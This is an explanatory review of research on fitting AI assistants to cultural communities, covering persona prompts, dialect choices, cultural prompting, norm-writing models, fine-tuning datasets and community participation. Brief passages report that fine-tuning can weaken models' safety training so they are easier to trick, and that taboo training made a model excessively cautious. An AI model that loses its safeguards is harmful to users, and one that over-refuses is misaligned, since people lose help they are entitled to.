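Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, tested whether an assigned race affects a model's apparent personality. They told three models to play people of different races, genders, incomes and ages, then gave them questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness. Ministral 14B scored 21 points higher on aggression when playing a Black man than when playing an otherwise identical white man, on a scale from 29 to 145. The gap was about 8 points in Qwen 3.5 9B and not statistically significant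 in GPT-5-nano. All three models scored higher on submissiveness when playing Asian men than when playing white men, by 5 to 12 points on a scale from 16 to 80.

A questionnaire score does not show how a companion would behave in conversation. But a builder who writes "you are a Black man" in a system prompt to get a friendly tone may also get unrequested traits, and those traits could change with the base model. The builder would do better to describe the tone without mentioning race.

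Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who used AI companions, and had them talk to two chatbots after choosing a race for each. The researchers instructed one chatbot to mention its race and the other to have no race. Nearly everyone preferred the chatbot instructed to have no race. Some thought it also portrayed the chosen race better, which suggests that users supply much of the identity themselves.

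The suggested opening questions came from the aggression and submissiveness questionnaires, so the conversations were not typical. Some participants still wanted a companion to show subtle cultural differences, and one suggested that it first ask users about their preferences and principles.

### Does familiarity make people trust too much?

One of these interviewees worried that a companion might use race to win trust it had not earned. The text experiments offer some reassurance, since AAE speakers trusted and relied on the AAE assistant less. In the voice study, however, raters found the chatbot more trustworthy when it spoke the same standard-English words in an African American voice, although its advice had not improved. This result is consistent with the early stages of over-trust, but it is only a warning sign because the study had eight raters and did not measure behaviour.

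A much larger experiment found that making a chatbot seem human did not generally increase trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o in their own languages. The most humanlike version had a local name, a human emoji, an informal style and a warm manner. On a five-point scale, users rated it 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest version.

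Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The averages for the two versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect bigger than 0.2. People sent more messages to the humanlike chatbot, by 0.25 standard deviations, so a company could mistake more use for more trust.

Humanlike design increased the trust that Brazilian participants reported, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with humanlike styling but no added warmth. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the country analysis made 108 comparisons, of which about five would look significant by chance. The conversations covered everyday subjects such as food, and people may react differently to medical advice in a familiar accent, especially after months of use.

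### Defaults and user control

An assistant serving speakers of African American English (AAE) is safer defaulting to standard English in written replies to factual and professional questions. It should still accept AAE without correcting it or asking the user to rephrase. Builders can test whether it does by collecting real user messages, having AAE speakers write standard English versions, and comparing the assistant's answers to both.

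Editing and autocomplete tools need a different default because the words belong to the user. They should normally leave dialect unchanged and offer a standard version when the user wants one, for example in a job application. Leaving dialect unchanged is also less risky than writing new text in it, which made some of the interviewees uncomfortable.

In most settings, letting users choose the assistant's dialect is probably better than having it imitate theirs automatically. An assistant that starts using African American English (AAE) after one message reveals a guess about the user, and even a correct guess may be unwelcome. With a dialect setting, people can choose AAE for casual chat and standard English for work. A separate voice setting would let them keep a familiar accent without dialect spellings. Builders should test any such voice with some deliberately wrong advice, to see whether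 users accept more of it than they do from another voice.

These defaults may not suit other languages. An Egyptian who asks for a recipe in dialect might find a reply in Modern Standard Arabic stiff. The Arabic tests measured only what models can write, so a builder of an Arabic assistant would have to let users try both to learn which they prefer to read.

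## Can a prompt make a general model serve a community well?

A builder can set an assistant's default dialect with a line in the system prompt, and can try to set its values the same way. If prompting made ChatGPT fit Koreans' values as well as a specialised model does, there would be little reason to train one. In tests with survey questions, telling a model whose views to represent usually brings its answers closer to those of the people named. But the answers still differ, and for some countries the instruction makes the match worse.

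### Five kinds of prompt

The table shows how a builder might use each method for a question about moving a parent into a care home. The norm in the last row is invented.

| Method | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Naming a culture | "You are a citizen of South Korea." |
| Taking on a persona | "You are a married woman of 52 in Busan, middle class, with a university degree." |
| Asking about the average member | "What share of adults in South Korea would choose each answer?" |
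| Anthropological prompting | "Think like an anthropologist who has lived among this woman's neighbours. Consider how her age, class, family ties and experiences shape what the question means to her, then answer." |
| Supplying norms | "Siblings usually discuss a parent's care together before anyone decides. Use this if it is relevant." |

The first four methods can only draw out what the model already associates with a culture. Supplying norms can also give the model information it lacks.

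Personas are meant to capture differences within a country. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) tested whether four older models gave the same answers as real survey respondents when told each respondent's region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. It used 303 personas from Egypt and 303 matching ones from the United States. With English prompts and partial credit for near misses, GPT-3.5 scored 47 out of 100 for the Egyptians and 66 for the Americans. The models also did worse for underrepresented groups, so a persona may work least well for the people a specialised assistant is meant to help.

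The same team proposed anthropological prompting, modelled on long-term fieldwork in a community. The prompt tells the model to consider an insider's and an outsider's view of the culture, and how personal experience shapes someone's answer.

In the Middle East study, asking about the average member made answers cluster too closely around the mean. Asking what share of people would choose each option, as in the table, at least lets the model describe disagreement.

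### Tao and colleagues' cultural prompting study

A widely cited early test of naming a culture is by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They gave five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models answered first as an average human being, then as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The team repeated this with ten variants of the description, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the results. (GPT-3 got only one variant.)

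The measure of fit was the straight-line distance on the map between the model's position and the country's:

$$d = \sqrt{(x_{\text{model}} - x_{\text{country}})^2 + (y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{country}})^2}$$

Here *x* is the scale from survival to self-expression values, and *y* is the scale from traditional to secular values. Naming the country in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, and GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo improved by slightly more. The match improved for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4 Turbo.

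The averages hide large differences between countries. The prompt reduced GPT-4o's distance from Jordan (4.10 to 0.36) but increased its distance from Finland (0.20 to 2.43) and Switzerland (0.45 to 2.48). Its default answers were already very close to Finland's, so nearly any change would have made the match worse. Still, the size of the error suggests that GPT-4o represents Finnish values poorly, which the close default match had hidden. The prompt also increased the distance from Taiwan (2.40 to 3.94), even though the default answers were already far from Taiwan's.

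### Do newer models respond better?

*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five models with downloadable weights. Beginning each question with a sentence such as "You are a citizen of Jordan" reduced the average distance for all five, by 29% (Llama 4) to 56% (Llama 3.3). In the original study, the reduction for GPT-4o was 35%.

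The researchers then used software to search for a better prompt. One language model proposed prompts, and the software tried them on the model being adapted and kept the one with the smallest average distance. The search used 80% of the countries, and the researchers scored the result on the other 20%, rotating the groups so that every country took a turn in the test. With a large model proposing the prompts, the best version of this search beat the handwritten prompt for four of the five models. Llama 4's distance fell from 2.01 to 0.82. But Llama 3.3 did better with the handwritten prompt (0.97 against 1.35), and when a very small model proposed the prompts, they were often worse than the handwritten one.

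The best results with current models come from *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026). The researchers asked four models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) what share of people in each of 40 countries would choose each answer. Their map has a smaller scale, on which the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' average distance from each country was 0.49 to 0.62. Naming the country cut that distance by 61% to 71%, to between 0.15 (Gemini) and 0.24 (Qwen).

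That is roughly twice GPT-4o's relative improvement, though better models may not be the only reason. Daryani and colleagues also asked for shares instead of a single answer and covered fewer countries. A map position can also make a model look more accurate than it is, since an answer that is too liberal on one question can cancel one that is too conservative on another. Khan and colleagues' steerability test compared answers instead of map positions, and its results were much less favourable to the older models it covered.

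Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were four of the five countries that the models placed least accurately. The models' picture of many countries was also out of date. The survey closest to a model's answer for a country was on average 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the latest one, which was itself at least three years old by 2026. Adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. South Korea was one of six countries whose values had shifted and then turned back, and none of the four models reproduced its reversal. A builder who has newer survey results would probably do better to put them in the prompt than to rely on the country's name.

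Cultural prompting did less for China in an earlier test. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave six models a survey based on Hofstede's dimensions. With English prompts, naming China reduced the models' total distance from Chinese scores by 30%, while naming the United States increased their distance from American scores by 4%, because most of them were already close. Yet GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models remained more than 20 points per dimension from Chinese scores on average, whatever the prompt. Naming China in a Chinese prompt left the models further from Chinese scores, in total, than naming it in an English one, so translating a prompt does not reliably strengthen it.

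### Anthropological prompting on practical tasks

All these studies used questionnaires. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried anthropological prompting on two kinds of practical task, with one small model for each. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only when a model finds most of what it should and raises few false alarms.

The prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 39 to 76 for detecting offensive language in Arabic and from 50 to 69 for detecting abusive language in Turkish. But its score for detecting gender bias in Chinese fell from 17 to 0, meaning the model correctly flagged no biased sentences.

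The prompt also lowered Qwen2.5 7B's scores on cultural facts for four of five countries, with Turkey's falling from 48 to 28. Qwen did poorly on this task even without the prompt. The questions asked whether a statement was true, and always answering "true" would have scored about 42 for China, where Qwen scored 36 without the prompt and 25 with it. The results may not carry over to stronger models, but they are a reason to test a cultural prompt on each task the assistant will perform.

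### How NORMCRAFT supplies norms

Writing norms into a prompt by hand works only for situations the builder has foreseen. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this step with two models. A small model, the norm writer, reads the user's request and lists up to three social norms that apply. A second, unchanged model, the responder, then uses the request and the list to write the reply. In the paper's example, someone asks about sunscreen, and the norms lead the responder to add advice about suitable clothing.

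The researchers trained the norm writer in three steps:

1. They took 610 statements of norms from 124 countries and regions out of existing collections.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the statements into 1,290 short scenes. In some the person had not yet acted, in others the person followed the norm, and in others the person broke it.
3. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B to read a scene and write the norm behind it. This took 37 minutes on one GPU.

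The scenes are meant to leave the norm unstated, so the model has to infer it. This norm-writing model never learns to write the final reply, so it can work with many different responders.

To score a reply, GPT-5.6 Luna listed the claims it made about norms and counted how many matched a reference norm. If reply *i* contains *n*ᵢ such claims, of which *m*ᵢ match, the scores across *N* replies are

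$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of replies with } m_i > 0}{N} \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{m_i}{\max(n_i, 1)}$$

If a reply makes four claims and only one matches, it counts fully toward coverage but 0.25 toward faithfulness. The table gives both scores, in percent, for Qwen3.5 4B's replies to two sets of requests.

| Set-up | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness |
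|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 |
| Fine-tuned responder | 58.8 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 34.9 |
| Untrained norm writer | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 |
| Untrained norm writer with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 |
| NORMCRAFT | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 |

On SafeWorld, NORMCRAFT scored 18.0 points higher than fine-tuning the responder in coverage and 14.1 points higher in faithfulness. On CultureBank, it scored 6.8 points lower in faithfulness. It scored higher on a multiple-choice test of social norms (97.7% against 83.5%), but mainly because the fine-tuned responder, which was trained on open-ended replies, often failed to answer in the required format.

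Most of the coverage gain on SafeWorld required no training. Asking the untrained 9-billion-parameter model to list norms first raised coverage by 20 of the 24 points that NORMCRAFT gained over the responder alone. When two people scored replies to 50 SafeWorld requests without knowing which system had written them, the untrained norm writer with three examples scored slightly higher than NORMCRAFT on coverage (75% against 73%) and faithfulness, but both differences were well within the range of chance. In the same check, NORMCRAFT still led the fine-tuned responder on coverage, but its lead on faithfulness was uncertain.

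Training helped more on CultureBank, where the untrained norm writers lowered coverage. Part of that drop comes from the scoring. On CultureBank, a norm writer that failed to produce a usable list scored zero, while on SafeWorld the responder answered without one.

For 291 of its 483 requests, SafeWorld also told the norm writers in their instructions that the behaviour described broke a norm. Real users would seldom mention this, so the gains might be smaller on ordinary requests, where the system must first notice that a norm is relevant.

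Larger responders gained less. Coverage on SafeWorld rose by 36 points for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, but by 13.5 points for one with 27 billion. The researchers did not test a frontier model as the responder. They did test Claude Opus 5.5 as the norm writer, with no special training. Its coverage (84.3%) was higher than NORMCRAFT's, but its faithfulness (49.4%) was lower. A builder who already rents a strong model could therefore start by asking it to list the relevant norms before it replies, and pay for training only if that doesn't work well enough.

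These scores measure agreement with a reference list, which may omit other valid customs, and they do not measure whether users found the advice helpful. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a list of norms can make a country seem uniform or a common practice seem obligatory. They recommend letting users dispute a norm and decline advice based on it.

### How to test a prompt

Builders should try several wordings of a cultural prompt, because the wording alone can create or hide the whole benefit. The largest shift Nguyen and Ahmad got from changing the tone, in Mistral 7B, was nearly three times GPT-4o's average gain from naming a country. Qwen2.5 3B shifted by only 0.11 units, so one model's sensitivity is a poor guide to another's.

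The test also needs a version with no cultural prompt. Without one, a Finnish builder using GPT-4o would not have known that the prompt was doing harm. Another useful control is a prompt that names a neighbouring country. Naming almost any non-Western country might move a model away from its Western default and so improve its score for Koreans. If "You are a citizen of Japan" works as well for Koreans as "You are a citizen of South Korea", the prompt has not drawn out much knowledge of Korea.

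Builders should set some questions aside while they write the prompt and use them only for the final test. Eren and colleagues held back countries but used the same ten questions throughout, so their search may have found instructions that suit those questions in particular. A builder who serves one community has no other countries to hold back, so needs new questions. Some of these should be ordinary requests for advice, since a model's survey answers are a weak guide to what it writes.

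Finally, the test should look for stereotypes. Daryani and colleagues checked whether models made countries too alike by dividing the spread of the models' positions by the spread of the real ones:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the models' country positions}}{\text{standard deviation of the surveyed country positions}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a model separates countries as widely as the surveys do. Most results were close to 1, but Claude's was 0.65 on the scale from traditional to secular values. A builder can make the same comparison within one community by giving the model personas of different ages and regions and comparing the spread of their answers with the spread in a survey.

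Some problems will not show up in the numbers, so someone also has to read the replies. The test should include requests where culture ought to make no difference, like fixing a spreadsheet formula. If the assistant brings up cultural values such as family honour in reply to these, the prompt is too strong.

### Who does the work?

Companies can tell users of a general-purpose assistant to write their own prompts to adapt it to their community. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) object in *Alignment Debt* that this blames a poor fit between product and user on the user's lack of skill. They define "alignment debt" as the extra effort people must make when an AI system does not suit their language, culture, internet connection or need for reliable information.

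Researchers surveyed 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, recruited through social media advertisements and through university, professional and technology networks. Respondents ticked the problems or concerns they had with AI tools, and the researchers sorted these into four types. Of the 385 people they could score, 51.9% reported cultural or linguistic problems, such as a tool misunderstanding their accent or language. Slow answers or the need for a stronger signal affected 43.1%, and wrong or unsourced answers affected 33.8%. Only 14.0% said they struggled with prompting or with being understood, and this was more common in Kenya (17.4%) than in Nigeria (6.1%).

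The paper scored only people who had ticked at least one relevant problem, so its finding that everyone scored had at least one type of problem was guaranteed. The survey also counted complaints but did not measure time or effort. It probably understates the difficulty for the wider population, since 95% of respondents were under 35, 85% had education beyond secondary school and 79% used AI every day.

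The low figure for prompting may understate how hard it is to adapt a general tool, because someone who rephrases a question in more standard English after the assistant misunderstands her may have ticked the language problem instead. A better prompt also would not remove the work of checking answers. About 85% of respondents checked AI answers against other sources, including 91.5% of those who complained about wrong or unsourced answers and 80.8% of those who did not. People with connection problems checked slightly less often, perhaps because checking also uses the connection, though chance could explain that difference.

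A specialised assistant can therefore be worth having even if it is only a general model with a good system prompt. The builder writes and tests the prompt once, so thousands of users don't have to explain their circumstances or learn which phrases work. However, the prompt cannot fix a weak signal, and a separate norm-writing step would slow each reply by an amount that Zhang and colleagues did not measure.

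A shared prompt also spreads the builder's mistakes to every user. Oyemike and colleagues suggest optional templates, local examples of good requests, and short clarifying questions after the first reply. For the woman with the ageing parent, one question about what her family has already discussed might help more than a long description of Korean values, and she could answer it in a sentence.

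## What does training on a community's data add, and what does it cost?

Unlike prompting, training a model further on a community's data changes its parameters. In recent experiments, this has helped small models follow instructions in languages they had handled badly and perform narrow tasks such as detecting abusive comments. There is much less evidence that it brings a model's judgments closer to the community's. It can also damage abilities the model already had.

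### Four training routes

Continued pre-training extends a model's original training with text from the community. It needs far more text than the other methods, often billions of words, but the text needs no labels. It can teach a model vocabulary, grammar and local facts. Developers normally follow it with instruction training.

Fine-tuning on examples takes from a few hundred to several hundred thousand requests, each paired with a good reply. It can teach a model a task, a format or a tone. If the examples cover a narrow range, the model may start to answer everything in their style.

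Preference training on a community's judgments requires community members to compare replies. It can change a model's tone, what it refuses and which considerations it puts first. But a builder who wants the model to fit the community's values better has to ask raters about those values directly, as well as which reply they prefer.

An adapter makes any of these routes cheaper. The developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra numbers. In the most common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the extra numbers correct a large table of parameters, *W*:

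$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

*A* and *B* are two thin tables that the training fills in, *r* is their width, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With *r* = 16, *A* and *B* together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. One copy of a base model can therefore serve several communities, each with its own small adapter. *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family* (2026) notes that limiting the correction in this way partly protects what the model already knows, but that forgetting can still occur if the new language or task requires a large change.

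The standard datasets used after pre-training contain little about culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. The model found cultural content in 65% of samples from a multilingual web collection used for pre-training, 12% of an instruction dataset, 18% of a preference dataset and under 1% of a reasoning dataset. The web figure gives small languages much more weight than they have online, and human annotators agreed only weakly on what counts as cultural. But the low figures for the later stages are plausible, because much of that data is mathematics and code. The model found cultural content in 68% of the Aya Dataset, which volunteers around the world wrote in their own languages.

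### From Sri Lankan news to training examples

*LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) is a set of training and test data for Sri Lanka. The team began with an online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English. They hoped for 385 respondents and got 205. They kept the 40 of 51 candidate values that more than half the respondents supported. Many people rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked about it by name, but supported it more when a question described a situation.

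The team then collected 73,068 English-language news items from 2009 to 2023, covering events such as the civil war, the Easter Sunday attacks and Covid-19. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to pick out 46,717 that illustrated a value and rewrite them as about 150,000 short examples, leaving out names and dates where possible. Each example has a situation, a value and an explanation of how the situation supports the value. In one, a university brings in the police to manage a student siege, which, according to the explanation, supports the value of authority. The team used Google Translate to produce the Sinhala versions, with a fixed glossary for the names of values.

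Three Sri Lankan annotators checked 100 of the labelled news items and 100 of the finished examples, less than 0.1% of the English examples. They largely agreed with each other, but their agreement scores do not measure how often GPT-5 Mini was right. The team also translated 500 Sinhala examples back into English and found that most of the meaning was preserved.

The survey shaped the data less than the design suggests. The keyword list for labelling the news includes eight values that fewer than half the respondents supported, among them peace (32%) and political freedom (43%). The examples contain no disagreement, because every situation has to support a value. A model can learn from them to defend the university's decision, but it can't learn from them that some students' families might call it unjust. The training data includes no Tamil, although Tamil speakers took part in the survey.

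### What LKValues changed

Muthugala and colleagues trained three base models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Cohere's Aya Expanse with 8 billion. They trained an adapter for each model and also fully fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model, which updates every parameter. The training data combined 120,000 LKValues examples in each language with 50,000 general Sinhala instructions, which were meant to keep the models from learning only to write explanations about values. The team chose this mixture after preliminary experiments but reports no results without the general instructions, so the effect of those instructions is unknown.

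The test has 1,000 questions in both languages. The team adapted 491 from Sri Lankan exam questions, and a Google model wrote the rest, which Sri Lankan students checked. For each question, the model being tested reads two statements, A and B, and replies that A, B, both or neither is justifiable. Any other reply is invalid.

| Model | English accuracy | Sinhala accuracy | Sinhala minus English | Invalid replies |
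|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, before training | 72.9% | 49.1% | −23.8 | 18.2% |
| Qwen 4B, full fine-tuning | 92.5% | 80.1% | −12.4 | 0.0% |
| Qwen 4B, adapter | 73.9% | 84.1% | +10.2 | 0.7% |
| Qwen 9B, before training | 72.6% | 56.3% | −16.3 | 13.8% |
| Qwen 9B, adapter | 73.6% | 73.5% | −0.1 | 1.2% |
| Aya 8B, before training | 81.3% | 65.5% | −15.8 | 0.1% |
| Aya 8B, adapter | 73.0% | 40.8% | −32.2 | 0.1% |
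| Gemma 4 31B, no LKValues training | 95.1% | 95.5% | +0.4 | 0.0% |

Much of the improvement in the Qwen models came from learning to reply in the required form. Before training, 34.5% of the 4B model's Sinhala replies were invalid, and about 75% of the valid ones were correct. After training, 80% of valid replies were correct with full fine-tuning and 84% with the adapter, a much smaller increase than in overall accuracy.

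The 9B model may not have learned to judge the statements. The published scores imply that a model could get about 74% of the questions right by always choosing A. With its adapter, the 9B model scored just under that in both languages, and it had chosen A in nearly all the mistakes in the team's error analysis. The 4B model with an adapter seems to have done the same in English, though not in Sinhala. Only full fine-tuning clearly beat always choosing A in both languages.

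After training, Aya was less accurate in both languages and often replied "neither" when one statement was right. But its written explanations improved, with scores from three Sri Lankan raters rising from 5.3 to 8.8 out of 10 in English and from 1.8 to 5.4 in Sinhala. The LKValues examples consist of explanations, so training on them improved Aya's explanations but not its ability to choose between statements. Muthugala and colleagues suspect that it needed longer training or different settings.

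The test is also a weak measure of values fit. One question is how to deal peacefully with a colleague who spreads false rumours, and the choices are to spread a false rumour about him or to talk to him calmly. Answering it in Sinhala requires good Sinhala but hardly any knowledge of Sri Lanka. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that many of the values are common to other societies. Google's Gemma 4 did better than every model trained on LKValues, so the results are better evidence that training can improve a small model's Sinhala and its ability to follow instructions than that it improves values fit.

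### One adapter for each culture

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* that general data about a culture transfers poorly to specific jobs, such as moderating comments. A model that has learned how important family is to Turkish survey respondents may still miss an insult in Turkish, or not know that the "OK" hand sign is offensive in Turkey.

Training on several cultures' data at once can also cause interference. If a question has different right answers in China and Spain, the examples from each country adjust the same parameters in opposite directions. Developers can name the culture in each example to help the model separate the cultures, but Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance still fell.

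Their system, CultureManager, addresses both problems. The builder supplies the task's name and a small sample of unlabelled texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes web searches about the culture and the task, summarises the pages it finds, and turns them into about 1,000 labelled examples in the format the model will process in use. Each culture has its own adapter. For each new text, the base model identifies the culture it comes from, and the software switches on that culture's adapter, or none if no culture fits. This step, called routing, was right more than 95% of the time on most tasks.

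The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over two tasks in each language, such as detecting hate speech, threats or spam.

| Language | Unadapted | Anthropological prompt | Fine-tuned on survey answers | Fine-tuned on the task's own data | CultureManager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 56.3 | 43.0 | 45.1 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 27.6 | 23.0 | 30.8 | 49.6 |
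| Spanish | 48.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 55.1 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 57.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 61.7 |

CultureManager beat fine-tuning on survey answers in every language, by 11.4 points on average. It beat the prompt alone by an average of 6.3 points, but by only 2.4 without the Chinese tasks. Its score on one Chinese task, detecting gender bias, typically varied by about 15 points between training runs. The prompt alone did better on offensive language in Arabic (76.2 against 69.4).

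The evidence for interference is mixed. Training on the combined survey answers of all five cultures lowered the average score in four languages, including by 8 points in Turkish. But with an expanded version of the same survey data, combining the cultures raised the score in three languages. The combined sets are larger, so the benefit of extra training data may sometimes outweigh the interference.

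CultureManager also made a small Qwen model better at telling true statements about a country's customs from false ones. For South Korea, the model's score rose from 38 to 61 with CultureManager, but only to 40 with the prompt.

### Local-language data about other subjects

Training data can change how a model handles culture even when the data is about something else. In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) asked models whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise a given statement as a stereotype. For example, the idea that Mexicans are lazy is a recognised stereotype in the United States but not in the other two countries. The models' answer was yes far too often.

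The team then fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on localised instruction data, meaning ordinary requests and replies in the country's main language. The data wasn't designed to teach stereotypes, and some of it was about programming. Detection improved in most cases. Qwen's F1 score for the Netherlands rose from 0.21 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Llama's for China rose from 0.36 to 0.40, but Mistral did slightly worse for China.

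More data did not reliably help. Llama's score for the Netherlands started at 0.371, fell to 0.355 with 10,000 Dutch examples, rose to 0.391 with 200,000 and fell to 0.381 with 400,000.

Cultural knowledge may not explain these gains. All three models also improved for the United States after more training in English, a language they already handled well. The Dutch datasets were translations or recreations of English ones, so only their language was Dutch. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious about offensive statements and that further training weakened this effect. In English, versions of Llama and Mistral without instruction training did better than the standard versions, which fits this explanation, but they did worse in Dutch and Chinese.

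### Lost abilities and weaker safety

If Spliethöver and colleagues are right, the same training that improves a moderation tool could make a public assistant less safe. They cite several studies in which fine-tuning weakened models' safety training, and several of the regional models in the six-country exam study were easier to trick than general-purpose ones. Training an assistant to stop refusing questions about homosexuality might also make it more willing to help with dangerous requests. Builders can reduce this risk by including examples of proper refusals in the training data and repeating the safety tests after every training run, in each language the assistant uses.

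Training on cultural data can also reduce general ability. Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter model, on the 15% of an instruction dataset labelled as cultural. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms but fell by 5.0 points in mathematics and 1.6 points in general knowledge. The examples were a poor source of local culture because the team had translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages. They note that data collected specifically for its cultural content has done better in earlier studies.

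They then kept the whole dataset and labelled each example by its cultural content, place, language, subject and task. They left out many of the labels at random so the model would not depend on them. Compared with the same training without labels, accuracy rose by 8.0 points on social norms and 2.3 on general knowledge, stayed the same in mathematics, and fell by 1.0 on everyday cultural facts. The team added all five kinds of label together, so the gains may not all come from the cultural ones. A builder can probably protect general skills by mixing local examples with ordinary ones instead of training on local examples alone.

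Training can also make a model too quick to see offence. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tested models on 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. In China, for instance, giving a man a green hat implies that his wife is unfaithful, while in Saudi Arabia the gift is welcome. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on questions that hid a taboo inside an ordinary request. The share of replies that broke a taboo fell from 67.5% to 22.0%, but accuracy on direct questions about taboos also fell, from 75.6% to 69.0%. The researchers attribute this loss of accuracy to excessive caution.

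The remedy was to add training questions based on the World Values Survey. The share of English cases in which the model both knew a taboo and respected it then rose from 29% to 75%. But that comparison covers only real taboos, so a model that objected to everything would also do well. A builder should also test harmless requests, such as one about a green hat for a Saudi friend.

### Stereotypes in synthetic data

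When a language model writes the training examples, it can fill them with clichés about the community. The LKValues team instructed GPT-5 Mini to emphasise Sri Lankan elements such as communal harmony and karmic justice. In one resulting example, a businessman's wife is arrested on suspicion of involvement in his death. The explanation refers to a "Buddhist-influenced belief in karmic accountability", although nothing in the situation involves religion. The team held this example back from training, yet the trained 9B Qwen model used the same phrase when asked to explain the arrest. A Sri Lankan Muslim or Hindu might wonder why the assistant brings up Buddhism in a police matter.

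CultureManager's published examples have similar faults. One presents strict obedience to rules as central to German working life and labels the statement true. No human checked the examples. Zhang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that human review would make the method slower and harder to scale.

That defence is weaker for a builder who serves one community. One person could read 1,000 examples in about 17 hours, at a minute each, so even a small nonprofit could have several members review them all. Reviewers should be free to rewrite examples as well as delete them, because deleting the clichés does not add the views that GPT-4o left out.

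### Upkeep when the base model changes

An adapter is a set of corrections to one model's parameters, so it does not work on a different base model. Changing the base model means training a new adapter and repeating the tests. Training may take little computing, as it did for NORMCRAFT, but settings that suit one model may harm another, as they did with Aya, and each new model may need several attempts. The examples also go out of date. LKValues, for instance, contains no news after 2023.

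A new base model can also make the old training unnecessary. On the Arabic tasks, CultureManager raised the smaller Llama model's average score from 31.0 to 57.2, but the larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 65.1 without adaptation, 67.2 with a prompt, and 67.6 with CultureManager. In Bengali, however, CultureManager raised the larger model's score from 33.0 to 50.7. Builders should therefore keep their test questions and training examples, test each new base model before training it, and retrain only if it falls short.

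### When to train

A prompt is enough when the builder can write down the instructions and the model follows them. Retrieval is better for facts that change or that users need to check, such as a clinic's opening hours, because the builder can correct a document without retraining the model. Training makes more sense when the model handles the language poorly, when the assistant has to do one narrow job thousands of times, or when it has to run on cheap hardware that cannot hold a larger model.

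Training may also help when a model can identify a norm but does not follow it. GPT-4o-mini identified a taboo and then broke it in 68% of He and colleagues' English cases. Builders should still try a prompt that asks the model to state the relevant norms before it answers, which the study did not test.

Neither Muthugala and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared their training with retrieval. The comparison would be especially useful for CultureManager, because the web pages that GPT-4o turned into training examples could have gone straight into the model's input. Until someone tests this, a builder whose model lacks only local facts has little reason to choose training over retrieval.

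The case for training is weakest for values. Yao and colleagues did not report that fine-tuning a model for a country closed the gap between the model's values and those of the country's people. A builder preparing an assistant for a question about moving a parent into a care home would need examples in which community members reach different answers and explain why. LKValues has 150,000 examples in each language, but it has no examples of this kind.

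## How should a community take part in designing and testing an assistant?

A builder who wants community members' different answers to the care-home question has to find those members and decide what to ask them and how much their answers will count. Inclusive design is a procedure for sharing these decisions with the community. Before work starts, the builder and the community agree on who sets the assistant's goals, who writes the test questions, who judges the answers, and who can change the assistant or stop it. Inviting people only to judge answers is easiest, but by then the builder has already decided what the assistant is for and what the test will measure.

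### For us, by us

The strictest form of community participation is "for us, by us", the principle that a group should develop the systems intended for it. Egede and colleagues trace its academic origins to disability studies and see it beginning to spread to work on race and AI. Disability activists' better-known slogan, "nothing about us without us", is less strict because it allows outsiders to build the system as long as disabled people have a say.

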